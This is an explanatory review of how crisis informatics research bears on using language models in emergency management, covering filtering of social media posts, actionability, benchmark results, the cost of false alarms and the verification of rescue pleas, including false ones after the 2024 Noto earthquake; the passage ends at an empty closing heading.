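# Lessons from crisis informatics for using language models in emergency management

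## How emergencies are managed and what crisis informatics studies

Crisis informatics is the study of how people and organizations produce, share and use information through technology in emergencies. The field grew alongside social media, and much of its research concerns the difficulty of turning messages into a useful response. Most messages about a disaster do not help responders, some are wrong or hours old, and many people in need never send one. Emergency services now face the same difficulty with language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can classify, summarize, translate and write text on request.

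### Who does what

The authorities usually learn of an emergency through an emergency call center, which answers calls to a number such as 911 in the United States or 112 in Europe. Call takers find out where the caller is and what has happened, and dispatchers send police, fire or ambulance crews. These field responders often work for different organizations. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer services.

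When an event becomes too large for the crews on duty, officials open an emergency operations center, where agencies gather information and coordinate resources. Its staff find boats, buses and generators, decide which agency gets them, and keep a shared record of closed roads and full shelters, but they rarely direct the crews at the scene. An emergency manager normally runs the center and, between disasters, writes plans, holds exercises and applies for grants. A public information officer issues warnings, answers reporters and corrects false reports. Aid agencies, including the Red Cross and government bodies such as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), provide shelter, food and money, often for months afterward.

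Many places have nobody to fill most of these posts. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026, *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*). One person may be planner, spokesperson and grant writer at once, which largely explains the appeal of software that can process and produce text.

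### One flood report

Suppose a river floods at night, and a resident of Mill Road has water on the ground floor and a mother who cannot climb the stairs. If the resident reaches a call taker, the call taker enters the address, the number of people and the depth of the water into the dispatch system, and a dispatcher sends a boat or adds the house to a queue. But in a large flood, the phone lines fill up. After twenty minutes on hold, the resident posts in an online neighborhood group that the water is over the sockets on Mill Road and the family needs a boat.

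Neighbors see the post before any official does, and one of them may come with a canoe. Others copy it into bigger groups, and by morning forty copies are circulating, most of them posted after the family got out. Then someone at the operations center finds a copy, or a digital volunteer does (a person who helps in a disaster remotely by collecting, checking, translating or mapping information). Before a crew can use it, that person has to work out which of the county's several Mill Roads it means and whether the call center already has the house on its list. They also have to find out when the resident wrote the plea, because the copy shows only when it was reposted.

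Once those points are settled, the post becomes an actionable report, one that a particular responder can act on now, given that responder's role, location and resources. A dispatcher can use it to send a boat to a house. An emergency manager who reads seven such posts about one street can infer that the embankment has failed. Posts used in this way build situational awareness, a general picture of what is happening, where, and how it is changing. Based on that picture, the manager may evacuate the next district, open a school as a shelter and ask a neighboring county for boats. The public information officer has to explain the evacuation in words that people will understand and follow, and an aid agency has to estimate how many beds to set up. Kaufhold's *Exploring the evolving landscape of human-centred crisis informatics* reports that, in real agencies, incident managers and public relations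 officers also need different things from social media, and that most available tools do not meet emergency managers' requirements.

In *Crisis Informatics*, Reuter and Kaufhold sort emergency messages by sender and recipient: residents to residents, residents to authorities, authorities to residents, and authorities to authorities. The Mill Road flood involves all four. A language model could handle text of any of these kinds, but some mistakes are much more serious than others. A badly written summary sent between two offices leads to an unnecessary phone call, while a wrong evacuation route sent to residents can kill people.

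### From case studies to sorting systems

*Crisis informatics* (Hagar, 2012) dates the term to a conference paper Hagar gave in 2006 on designing a course in crisis information management. Hagar describes the field as the study of how information, people and technologies connect in disasters. She traces its roots to sociology, beginning with a 1950s University of Chicago project that systematically studied how people behave in disasters. According to Reuter and Kaufhold, some later sociological work suggests that people in danger mostly act rationally, seldom panic and organize help among themselves.

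Hagar studied the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, in which the authorities destroyed about 10 million animals. Hagar told the magazine Information Age that the government put a lot of useful advice for farmers on the web when only 25% of them had internet access.

Studies of single events followed. Reuter, Hughes and Kaufhold (2018), in *Social Media in Crisis Management*, list several dozen, starting with September 11, 2001, when citizens set up wikis (web pages that visitors can edit) to collect information about missing people, and FEMA and the Red Cross published status reports online. After a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in April 2007, Leysia Palen and colleagues at the University of Colorado traced how students and others shared what they knew on Facebook and elsewhere and worked out victims' names before the university released them. Palen's group later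 described emergency response as "an expanded social system" in which information moves through public as well as official channels, a definition that later reviews still quote. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, Kate Starbird and Palen studied people far from the country who translated messages, and coined the term "digital volunteers". Other volunteers put reports on an online map.

Agencies were slower than the public to go online. Amanda Hughes and colleagues found that few of the fire and police departments they examined used online channels in their response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Ira Helsloot and Jelle Groenendaal studied tweets about a large fire at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2011. They found that most held no new relevant information for the government, and that the government's own tweets were hard to find among those from citizens.

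Researchers built software to handle the large volume of text. A program from 2010 treated Twitter users as sensors and detected Japanese earthquakes from their posts. Later systems grouped posts by event, sorted them by topic and summarized them. Information overload was one of the barriers local emergency managers in the United States reported when Linda Plotnick and Starr Roxanne Hiltz asked what kept them from using social media well. Others included doubts about trustworthiness and a lack of trained staff and guidelines.

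Reuter and colleagues point out that most crisis informatics studies used Twitter, although Facebook had about six times as many users, because Twitter's public data was easy to collect and its short messages were easy to process. Most studies also used English-language data, and the early ones mainly covered American events. A sorting system built on such data may do worse on a Creole text message or a long post in a village Facebook group, and the researchers would have had few ways to notice.

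### From labeled examples to plain instructions

Most of the earlier systems were text classifiers, programs that assign each message to one of a fixed set of categories. To build one, people first read thousands of posts from past disasters and label each by hand, say as "request for rescue", "damage" or "irrelevant". A program then adjusts its internal settings until its labels agree with the human ones, and after that it can label new posts at great speed. Lei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management*, survey many versions of this method, most of them based on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that represents the meaning of words in context. (Lei and colleagues count BERT itself as a large language model. In everyday use the term now means systems that also write.)

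The main weakness of classifiers is their need for labeled examples. A classifier trained on English posts about hurricanes has had no examples of chemical leaks or of posts in Tagalog. People have to label new examples, and these are needed most in the first hours of an unfamiliar disaster, when nobody has time to label them. Researchers have tried to make do with fewer labels, for example by having the program pick out the posts it would learn most from, but each new category still needs some.

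A newer language model needs only an instruction in ordinary words, such as "list the posts in which someone asks to be rescued, and give the address if there is one". Researchers call this zero-shot prompting, or few-shot prompting if the instruction includes a few examples. An agency can change the categories during a flood by rewriting the instruction. One model can handle many languages and can produce summaries, translations and draft warnings as well as labels. Kaufhold expects such methods to help emergency services adapt a system to a particular disaster more easily and quickly.

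Language models that write text can also make errors that a classifier cannot. A classifier can at worst give the Mill Road post the wrong label, but a language model may summarize it as "family of four trapped on the roof" when the resident mentioned neither a number nor a roof. Nothing in the wording of such a summary shows which details are invented. Answers can also change with the wording of the request, so two officers who phrase the same instruction differently may get different lists from the same posts. A classifier normally gives the same post the same label every time.

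The usual remedy for invented content is retrieval, in which a model answers from documents fetched when the question is asked instead of from its training alone. Lei and colleagues describe a system that fetches current alerts from official sources before it writes. Retrieval makes invention less likely, but it does not help if the fetched document is out of date, and a model can still misread a correct one.

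SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European academics for the European Commission, concludes that AI does well on standardized tasks with plenty of data, such as assessing damage from satellite images. It finds AI not yet suited to new or highly varied situations, cases without suitable training data, or decisions that involve moral trade-offs. The review covers all kinds of AI, including weather models. A lack of training data is a bigger problem for a classifier than for a model that works from instructions. The concern about moral trade-offs applies fully to both, since someone still has to decide whether the last boat goes to Mill Road or to the nursing home.

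Language models can be used in emergency work to filter reports, answer the public and route aid, and crisis informatics offers a useful distinction for testing each use. In filtering, finding posts about a flood is much easier than finding posts a crew can act on. In answering the public, a model may say something correct about flooding but fail to give the protective action, meaning what a person at risk should do, such as evacuate, shelter or boil water. For routing aid, Lei and colleagues describe systems that turn each request and each offer of help into a list of numbers and pair those that lie closest together. These systems can match only the needs people report, and the people worst off may have no power, signal or account. Researchers call the gap between who needs help and who reports needing it reporting bias.

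### Precision, recall and base rate

Judging a filter requires three measures. For example, a filter might search 100 posts, 5 of which are real requests for rescue, and flag 8, 4 of which are real requests. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real requests, here 4 of 8, or 50%. Recall is the share of real requests that the filter flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. The base rate is the share of all posts searched that are real requests, here 5 of 100, or 5%.

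The base rate has a strong grip on precision. The filter in the example wrongly flags 4 of the 95 other posts, about 4%. Let it keep that error rate and its 80% recall, but give it 1,000 posts with the same 5 requests among them. It still finds 4, and now it also raises about 42 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 9%. On a set of 100 posts in which 50 are requests, the very same filter would reach about 95%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and a share f of the other posts wrongly flagged,

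precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

A researcher who tests a filter on a collection in which half the posts are requests will therefore report a figure that no operations center will see in practice. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a program that flags nothing is right about 95 of the first 100 posts. Recall is harder to measure in a real disaster, because somebody has to read the posts that the filter discarded.

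### What emergency managers want

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Aspen Digital, a program of the Aspen Institute, held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organizations. Greenberg and Anderson report that in the first series, officials from 14 American states, counties, cities and towns most often named public information and warning as the function most critical to their mission. They most often named situational awareness as the function that takes the most time and resources, whatever the size of their jurisdiction. They watch several platforms at once and copy what matters from one to another by hand, which one county official called "hand jamming."

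Participants across the whole series proposed 40 uses for AI. They rated uses tied to situational awareness as the most valuable and prioritized planning about half as often. Other proposals included drafting and translating warnings, supporting call centers and matching needs with resources. Some of this had already begun. One state official had used an internal language model to cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. The only emergency manager in one jurisdiction had a model do research at night for the plans he wrote during the day.

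Much of the use was informal. Some participants had a model that their organization had approved, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. Those who did so said they entered only public information, because they did not fully understand how the companies store their data. That precaution protects residents' privacy but does not prevent errors in the output. Managers in organizations without an approved model worried that staff, especially less experienced staff, would miss these errors and base recommendations on them. Aspen Digital held the workshops as part of a larger project, the AIDE Initiative. The initiative's report, *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), treats the use of personal accounts as a sign of both risk and unmet demand.

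The workshops are a good source on what interested officials hope for and fear from AI, but they are weak evidence of how well it works. Fourteen jurisdictions are a small sample, the Markle Foundation set up the project to advance AI in the field, and nobody checked the time savings that participants described.

For *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 professionals from different regions of the United States at length and identified 136 specific uses for AI in seven categories. They describe commercial products as extremely costly and mostly narrow in purpose. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,179 commercial products with some AI component. An office with one employee and dozens of small tasks can hardly buy a separate product for each, so it will probably use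 a free or inexpensive general chatbot instead. The AIDE Initiative's planned pilots will therefore build training and review procedures around tools that agencies already have or can easily get.

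## Relevant reports and actionable reports

If an emergency manager gives a chatbot ten thousand posts about a flood, "Find the relevant posts" is a poor instruction, because any post that concerns the event is relevant, even "Praying for everyone in Millbrook tonight." A post is informative if it also tells readers something about the situation, as "Half of Millbrook has no power" does. A report is actionable only if a particular responder can act on it now.

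Whether a report is actionable depends on who reads it and what they need to do at the time. If someone posts that the Route 9 bridge is flooded, a road crew with barriers in its truck can drive out and close the bridge. A medic treating a patient in the next town can't use the post unless the patient needs a hospital across the river, in which case the ambulance has to take another road. Once the crew has closed the bridge, the crew no longer needs the post, even though it is still true.

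Anyone who knows about a flood can judge from a post alone whether it is relevant. Judging whether it is actionable also requires knowing who is asking for the information, where they are and what they have already done. If the prompt leaves out these details, even an excellent language model will at best return informative posts.

### What responders could use

Zade, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *From situational awareness to actionability*, interviewed and surveyed responders in a variety of jobs about what makes information usable. Earlier studies had mostly looked for posts that improve the general picture of an event. Zade and colleagues found that usefulness varies with the responder's role, and they invited researchers to model actionability separately for different roles. Their responders counted a report as actionable if it could help them or their organization "assist, enact,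 or expedite the solution" right then. The post about the bridge can therefore be actionable for a medic who cannot use it but can pass it to someone in the organization who can. Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets*, later based a test of language models on this definition.

Agencies often pass posts on to others. For *Situational Awareness Enhanced through Social Media Analytics*, Snyder, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019) interviewed eight American law enforcement officers and five members of the Coast Guard, all of whom had seen or used SMART, a Purdue University program for monitoring tweets. Almost none of them acted on a post alone. Police cannot get a warrant based on a tweet, and others doubted that posts were accurate. They sent somebody to look, or checked reports of power cuts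 and forwarded them to the utility company. Their response also depended on the subject of the post. A report of heatstroke at a festival could bring medical staff at once, while a report of a crime led to more monitoring.

Coche, Montarnal and colleagues observed in *Actionability in a situational awareness world* (2021) that few practitioners had adopted any of the social media tools researchers had spent a decade designing for emergency decision-makers. They proposed building actionable information into the standard model of situational awareness, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley. In this model, a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands how they relate and projects what will happen next. The model doesn't specify which elements deserve attention, and that depends on the task.

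Several of the same researchers had already watched 911 staff make that choice. *Role Playing Next Generation 9-1-1* (Grace, Tapia and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop at an American call center that handles more than 3,000 calls a day. Six call takers and dispatchers acted out emergencies, including a fight between high school students. The person playing the caller was so uncooperative that the call taker had to ask four times for a usable address. Staff at the center work through the "Six W's": where, what, weapons, who, when and why. One of them said everything else can "honestly, be thrown in the trash".

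The address and the word "fight" were enough to send police. An officer on the way then radioed to ask about weapons, but the caller did not know whether there were any. A player in the role of social media analyst saw a handgun in a live video and typed this into the call record, and the dispatcher read it out to the officers. Most of what the video showed would not have helped them, since they already knew that students were fighting and where. The handgun report mattered because it answered the question the caller could not. One participant guessed that an analyst would not need twenty answers and would be "just trying to get one".

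The staff invented both the call and the posts, so the exercise is good evidence of what they would want to know, but not of how often people write such posts or how quickly an analyst would find them.

### From a stream of posts to a dispatcher's screen

A filtering system normally collects posts, removes duplicates, classifies what remains, ranks the results and passes the top of the list to a person. Language models can take over the classifying and help with most of the other steps. An error at any step carries through to the end, because each step works only on the output of the one before.

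Kaufhold, Rupp and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating information overload in social media during conflicts and crises*, built such a system before current language models existed and tested it with fire departments in Dortmund and Hamburg. It collected posts from Facebook, Google+, Twitter and YouTube that matched keywords such as "fire" or "gas leak". In Dortmund, the keywords stayed the same throughout the four-week trial in 2017. The system missed some important local events, and one user complained that its results were often hours or days old and came from press offices. In Hamburg, staff and technical experts kept revising the keywords. The department liked the results enough to ask for a second trial during the G20 summit that July, when the system alerted it to a train carrying thousands of protesters.

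Removing duplicates would reduce the forty copies of the Mill Road plea to one entry. Kaufhold and colleagues went further and grouped messages into "alerts" by type of event, time and place. One participant objected that grouping by place is not enough because many messages carry no location. Merging can also hide new information, for example if the thirty-eighth copy adds that a second family is on the roof next door and the program treats it as a repeat.

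The system used two simple statistical classifiers, one for fires and one for floods, to mark tweets as relevant or irrelevant. The fire classifier agreed with human labels on 73.3% of tweets and the flood classifier on 76.1%. People had marked 66% of the flood tweets as relevant, so a program that called every flood tweet relevant would have scored only about 10 points lower than the flood classifier.

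Ranking decides what a busy person sees first. Purohit, Castillo and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking of Social Media Alerts with Workload Bounds in Emergency Operation Centers*, asked how many requests an officer catches for a given amount of reading. If the system shows the top k messages every t minutes, the officer reads

workload = k × 60 / t

messages an hour. In their example, one message every ten minutes (6 an hour) catches 48% of the requests, two every ten minutes (12 an hour) catch 70%, and ten every ten minutes (60 an hour) catch 99%. The first 12 messages an hour therefore find 70% of the requests, and the next 48 add only 29 percentage points. Larger, rarer batches are more efficient. Reading the top ten once an hour catches 73%, slightly more than 12 messages an hour spread over ten-minute intervals, but a plea may then wait most of an hour before anybody reads it.

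Purohit and colleagues tested the method on tweets from six disasters. At the same workload, the method caught different shares of the requests in different disasters, so no single setting suits them all. The tweets were a favorable sample because people had addressed them to response agencies. Between 18% (the 2015 Nepal earthquake) and 48% (a 2013 tornado in Oklahoma) of the tweets were requests that an agency could serve. The share would be far lower in an open stream. The researchers did not test the system with working officers, and they suspected that 60 messages an hour might be too many.

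A good filter can still fail at the last step, handing over. In the role plays, a report did not count until it was in the dispatch software, where everyone on the call could read it. Even then, a software fault kept call notes off the dispatchers' screens unless the call taker typed a period and pressed enter. In the German trials, the system rated the quality of each alert, and seven of the 21 people Kaufhold and colleagues interviewed objected that they could not see how. Some had noticed that it rated news reports from hours or days earlier above possible eyewitnesses.

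### The shared tests

Researchers compare filters on shared tests, where every team uses the same posts and human labels. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running American series of these tests, had a track called Incident Streams. *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track* (2021), a participating team's report, explains that teams had to find the important messages in streams of posts from real crises, classify each post by type of information, and estimate its priority. The organizers normally ran two editions a year and added each test set to the training data afterward.

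Estimating priority is closer to what a dispatcher does than sorting by topic is. But the track gave each post a single priority score for everybody, so the post about the bridge would rank the same for the road crew as for the medic.

CrisisBench, from 2021, pooled labeled collections that different groups had built and set common tasks on them. Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, report that models of the BERT family typically did better than older methods in that work. Language models are usually tested on another collection, HumAID, which has about 77,000 English-language tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019. Paid workers put each tweet into one of ten categories, such as "injured or dead people", "infrastructure and utility damage" or "requests or urgent needs". The labels don't record who might use a tweet, so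 HumAID can measure whether a model tells kinds of information apart, but not whether it can identify actionable reports.

### How language models do on them

These tests usually report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with 50% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of about 0.62. The score is high only if both parts are high.

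Imran and colleagues gave six models the HumAID test tweets. GPT-4o did best, with an overall F1 of 0.76 when given only instructions, just below the 0.78 of RoBERTa, an older classifier trained on labeled tweets. Adding examples to the instructions rarely helped. The GPT models did worst on floods and best on earthquakes, and all models did worse on disasters in countries where English is not the native language.

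Requests and urgent needs were a weak point for the GPT models. Imran and colleagues write in their introduction that every GPT model scored below 0.60 on this category, but their detailed results show this only for GPT-3.5 when it was given examples (0.50 to 0.58). GPT-4 scored between 0.66 and 0.74, and GPT-4o between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4o classified 24% of the requests as rescue, volunteering and donation because it confused calls for help with reports of help already under way, which is a serious error for a dispatcher.

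Newer models do not always score higher on this task. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on ten of the HumAID disasters. GPT-4o, the oldest of the full-sized models, consistently scored highest. They also tried three instructions of different length and detail with GPT-4o. The F1, averaged over all categories, stayed between 0.60 and 0.61, and the simplest instruction did best.

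In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that an agency can run on its own computer. With instructions alone, the model found 68% of the requests, but only about 10% of the posts it flagged as requests were correct. The researchers then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on labeled tweets. Afterward it correctly identified the type of disaster for 98.8% of tweets and the type of information for 79.6%, but its F1 on requests was still only 0.62.

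| Test | Model and method | F1, injured or dead people | F1, requests or urgent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Molek and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, instructions only | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, with similar labeled tweets as examples | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.62 |

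The test in the first row was easier because Imran and colleagues left out the catch-all category "other relevant information", which is among the hardest in the other two rows.

Han and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to the labels. For example, one tweet reads "We urgently need food and water. Red Cross is coming to help." The human label is "requests", but the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 both chose "rescue", and either answer is defensible. When the researchers gave GPT-4 300 tweets from the pairs of categories that their own model confused most, it matched the human label on only 22%. This does not prove that the labels are at fault, because the sample was chosen to be hard and a weak model would also disagree with the labels. However, GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-4o, which also suggests a problem with the labels. If unclear categories are lowering the scores, a low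 F1 understates how well a model reads the tweets, and better models will not raise the score much.

Han and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model's confidence averaged 97% when it was wrong, nearly as high as when it was right. Its confidence therefore gives an agency almost no help in choosing which posts staff should check.

GPT-5.1 is the newest model in any of these tests, and most of the others are small or old. Stronger models may well do better at distinguishing requests for help from reports of aid.

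However, better reading cannot recover information that a post leaves out. Molek and colleagues measured how much is missing. They used GPT-4o to check 1,651 tweets, all labeled by human workers as requests or urgent needs, for six details that British emergency services use in reports: where help is needed, what happened, what hazards stand in the way, how to get in, what people need and how many need it. On a sample of 60 tweets from three categories, GPT-4o agreed with the first author on 356 of 360 answers.

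A quarter of the requests contained none of the six details, and nearly two thirds contained at most one. Only 18 of the 1,651 contained four, and none contained more. Reports of injuries or deaths were more detailed, but only 9% of them contained four or more.

These counts overstate how useful some tweets are, because naming a city was enough for the location to count, and a boat crew needs a more specific location than that. They also understate the usefulness of short reports such as "The Route 9 bridge is flooded," which would get two or three points out of six, although the road crew needs to know nothing else. The score measures how complete a report is, but a very incomplete report can be the one a responder is waiting for, as the handgun in the role play suggests.

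### What false alarms cost

Suppose a flood produces 100,000 posts, of which 500 (0.5%) are actionable for somebody in the operations center. A filter with 90% recall finds 450 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,500 posts, it adds 4,975 false alarms, so staff have 5,425 posts to check, and only about one in twelve is actionable. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 181 hours, or fifteen people working a twelve-hour shift.

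If the filter wrongly flags only 1% of the other posts, it adds 995 false alarms. Checking all 1,445 flagged posts takes about 48 hours of work, enough to occupy four people for the same shift. With a base rate this low, the workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. The filter misses 50 actionable posts in both cases, and finding them would add only 100 minutes of checking.

The 5% figure is realistic for a small model. Molek and colleagues had several models pick out the 18 most complete of the 1,651 requests. The best was a version of Google's Gemma 3 small enough to run on a laptop. It forwarded 97 tweets, including 16 of the 18, for a recall of 89%. The other 81 were false alarms, which is 5% of the 1,633 tweets it should have rejected. The task was easier than filtering tweets in a real flood, because people had already removed everything that was not a request.

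An agency can run a second filter over whatever the first one flags. If each filter keeps 90% of the actionable posts and 5% of the rest, and if their mistakes are unrelated, the two together leave 405 actionable posts and about 249 others. Staff could check those in 22 hours, but the agency would miss 95 actionable posts instead of the 50 it would miss with one filter. In practice, the filters will share some mistakes. If one model flags an appeal for donations as a plea for help, the next one probably will too.

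The total is sensitive to the assumption that staff spend two minutes on each flagged report. If they could dismiss each false alarm in ten seconds and spent two minutes only on true reports, reviewing the 5% filter's flags would take about 29 hours instead of 181. A list that shows the reason for each flag might therefore save as much time as a better model.

### Does removing overload solve triage?

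The hopeful case for language models is roughly that they solve triage, the decision about who gets help first. The argument is that too much information kept agencies from using social media, and language models can reduce the amount.

Overload was an obstacle. Kaufhold and colleagues cite a survey of 477 American county emergency managers, in which those who felt more overloaded were less likely to take up social media, while tools that group messages made managers more willing to use it. But they also cite a study of American public agencies whose main barriers were organizational. The responders Snyder and colleagues interviewed describe several such barriers, which a better filter would not remove. Many agencies could not spare anyone to monitor social media, Facebook's terms kept monitoring programs out, and staff were often unsure what the law let them read or act on.

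Agencies may have rejected the older tools because the tools filtered badly, and they might accept better ones. The German trials give this explanation some support. The same software disappointed users in Dortmund and pleased them in Hamburg, and the main difference was how well the keywords were maintained. A language model that needs no keywords would remove that task.

The best-supported claim is that models reduce the number of posts people have to read. Gemma 3, running on a laptop and without any training on disaster posts, filtered out 94% of the tweets and missed only two of the 18 that mattered. Agencies that prefer their own small classifier can now train one with far less human labeling. Ativo and colleagues trained two small models that correct each other, using labels from GPT-4o and as few as five human-labeled tweets per category. With so few human labels, this method beat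 the established ones, but the small models beat GPT-4o on only some of the disasters.

Even crude filtering seems to help people in real events. Several users of SMART, which then relied mainly on keywords, told Snyder and colleagues that it sped up their decisions by up to 15 or 20 minutes during large events and severe weather. These were the users' own estimates, and the interviewers were researchers from the group that developed the software. Still, 20 minutes is a lot of time in a flood, and a language model should filter better than a keyword list.

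A short list of posts is not enough for a dispatcher to decide where to send the last boat. The dispatcher has to compare needs, and the tweets that Molek and colleagues examined mostly lack the details required to do so. A filter also cannot rank people who never posted. A model might fill in some of the missing details by combining several partial posts about one house, or by replying to ask for the street and the number of people. None of these tests included either approach.

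Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that sorts posts by type of event, informativeness and type of need. Its developers plan to turn it into an agent that emergency staff can question during a disaster, but nobody has used it in one yet. The researchers say it would support situational awareness, a more modest aim than triage.

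The role plays suggest a narrower use in which more of the filter's results would be useful. A dispatcher with an open call and one missing fact could have a model search only the posts from that street in the past hour. If one in twenty of those posts helps, roughly half of the posts returned by the filter with 90% recall and 5% false alarms would be useful, compared with one in twelve when it searches the full stream. This kind of search requires each post's location, but according to Snyder and colleagues, only 1% to 2% of tweets normally carried a location tag, and at most 10% did during a crisis.

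## Checking whether a report is true, current and located

Suppose the Mill Road plea passes the filter and reaches a dispatcher. Before sending a boat, the dispatcher needs to know whether there is really a family with water on the ground floor, whether they are still there, which Mill Road it is, and whether another crew or the neighbor with the canoe has already taken them out.

Whether a report is true, whether it is current and where it happened are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A post can give a family's exact address when the family is already in a school gym. A photograph may prove that the street flooded, but only the dispatch log or someone on the spot can show that the family is out. An agency that marks reports only as "verified" or "unverified" doesn't record which of these questions it has answered.

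### Checking by hand

The most common check is to look for a second, independent source, such as a post from across the street with different wording and a photo from another angle. Forty copies of the same plea count as only one source.

A volunteer can check a picture with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies online and so catches old photos passed off as new. The Japan Fact-Check Center lists reused footage first among its five types of false disaster posts, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*, a nippon.com review of a book by the journalist Jun Hori. But the search finds nothing if somebody has just generated the image. Hori interviewed a man who in 2022 had used AI to make a convincing picture of flooded homes in Shizuoka in about a minute. Jiji Press' *Aomori Quake Disinformation Spreads on Social Media* (2025) reports that fake videos, apparently made with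 AI, spread after the Aomori earthquake of December 2025.

A map shows whether the address exists and whether the street is low enough to flood. The last step is to call the nearest crew or the sender, who may be the only person who knows whether the family still needs a boat.

Even a call can fail to confirm a true report. During heavy rain in July 2017, officials in Oita Prefecture, Japan, searched tweets with software from NICT, a national research institute. According to a slide presentation by Kentaro Torisawa of NICT, *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介* ("Introduction to initiatives and studies at the NICT", 2024), the first news that floodwater had swept away a railway bridge came from Twitter. The railway company did not yet know about the bridge when the news reached it.

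An exercise with simulated posts gives some idea of how long checking takes. *On Using Synthetic Social Media Stimuli in an Emergency Preparedness Functional Exercise* (Hampton, Bhatt and colleagues, 2015) describes a drill in a midwestern American city that simulated a pair of radiological attacks. The researchers built a feed of about 32,000 messages, which arrived at about two a second. Roughly three quarters had nothing to do with the attacks. Twenty-eight public information officers took part, and the researchers recorded the screen of the city's officer, who had the largest Twitter following of the group.

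He noticed the first posts about radiation in under a minute and the first about the explosion in about 90 seconds. To check them, he looked at the senders' profiles and the map, and he repeatedly phoned the fire command center. He also emailed posts to fire and police officials, but none replied by email.

Several hours into the simulation, a prominent account posted that a man with a ticking backpack was at a community college. The organizers had not planned the post and never found out who wrote it. The officer called his police and fire contacts and a person playing an FBI agent, spoke to the account's owner, and announced that the report was a rumor. The episode took fifteen minutes.

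At that pace one officer clears four reports an hour, and forty would take ten hours. This estimate comes from a single bomb scare, so the average pace could be faster or slower. A bomb threat probably needs more calls than a flooded house, but the people he called were taking part in a drill, and the researchers had deliberately kept the feed slow enough for a person to read.

The drill also exposed a weakness in judging posts by their sender. A software fault put the officers' names on several hundred invented messages. No other officer shared the city officer's posts until the researchers announced that they had fixed the fault.

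### False pleas after the Noto earthquake

The communications ministry's *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (MIC, 2024) reports how many rescue requests were false after a major earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula on January 1, 2024. D-SUMM, an NICT system, searched a tenth of all Japanese-language posts on X and found 1,091 reports of people seeking rescue in the first 24 hours. Other posts contradicted 254 of these reports, and NICT later judged 104 of the 1,091 to be false, or roughly one in ten. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, NICT had judged one of 573 to be false.

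D-SUMM did not decide what was true. For each report it looked for posts that disputed it, such as a warning that a rescue request was a hoax, and put a caution mark on the report if it found any. Staff examined the marked posts afterward. They checked whether the address existed, looked for the original post and read what else that account had written, and compared the plea with news stories about hoaxes. They also searched the web and checked whether X had suspended the account. Torisawa gives the results by place:

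| Place named in the plea | Posts asking for rescue | Contradicted by other posts | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzu | 268 | 8 | 8 |
| Wajima | 306 | 150 | 0 |
| Nanao | 101 | 96 | 96 |
| Ishikawa Prefecture, no town given | 219 | 0 | 0 |

All eight false pleas in Suzu gave addresses that do not exist. The 96 false pleas in Nanao matched hoaxes reported in the news. D-SUMM found only one post disputing them, so the 96 may well be copies of a single plea.

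Claims that a report is a hoax also need to be checked. In Wajima, five posts cast doubt on 150 pleas, and NICT could not show that any of the 150 was false. Torisawa writes that this was the first time since the system opened to the public in 2016 that his team had confirmed posts calling true reports hoaxes. An officer who discarded every disputed post would have removed 104 false pleas along with 150 that nobody has shown to be false.

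The count is an estimate, and Torisawa warns that the true number could be higher or lower, because nobody visited the houses and the checkers never saw false pleas that nobody had disputed. X reported about 21,000 posts with false or misleading content about rescue requests, some twenty times the figure scaled up from NICT's 10% sample. MIC does not explain how X counted.

Some pleas for help are copies of other people's posts. *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告* (Shibuya and Nakazato, 2024), a preliminary report on false information after the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake, analyzed 2.3 million posts from the first three days. It found 3,938 near-identical posts that followed 54 patterns, with the most popular pattern repeated 1,742 times. About 92% of the copies came from accounts whose profiles suggested that the owner did not use Japanese. X pays some users according to views, and the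 researchers suspect that money was a common motive, although some people probably copied pleas out of goodwill.

Some of the copied pleas gave invented addresses and others gave real ones. Those with real addresses are harder for a dispatcher to judge, because they pass the map check and someone may have been trapped there when the plea was first posted.

False pleas for help can divert rescue crews as well as attention. Police in Ishikawa sent a rescue team after reading that a family was trapped under a collapsed building, but found that the plea was false. They later arrested the writer, a company employee from Saitama, who said he had hoped for a big reaction online.

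### What the text alone can show

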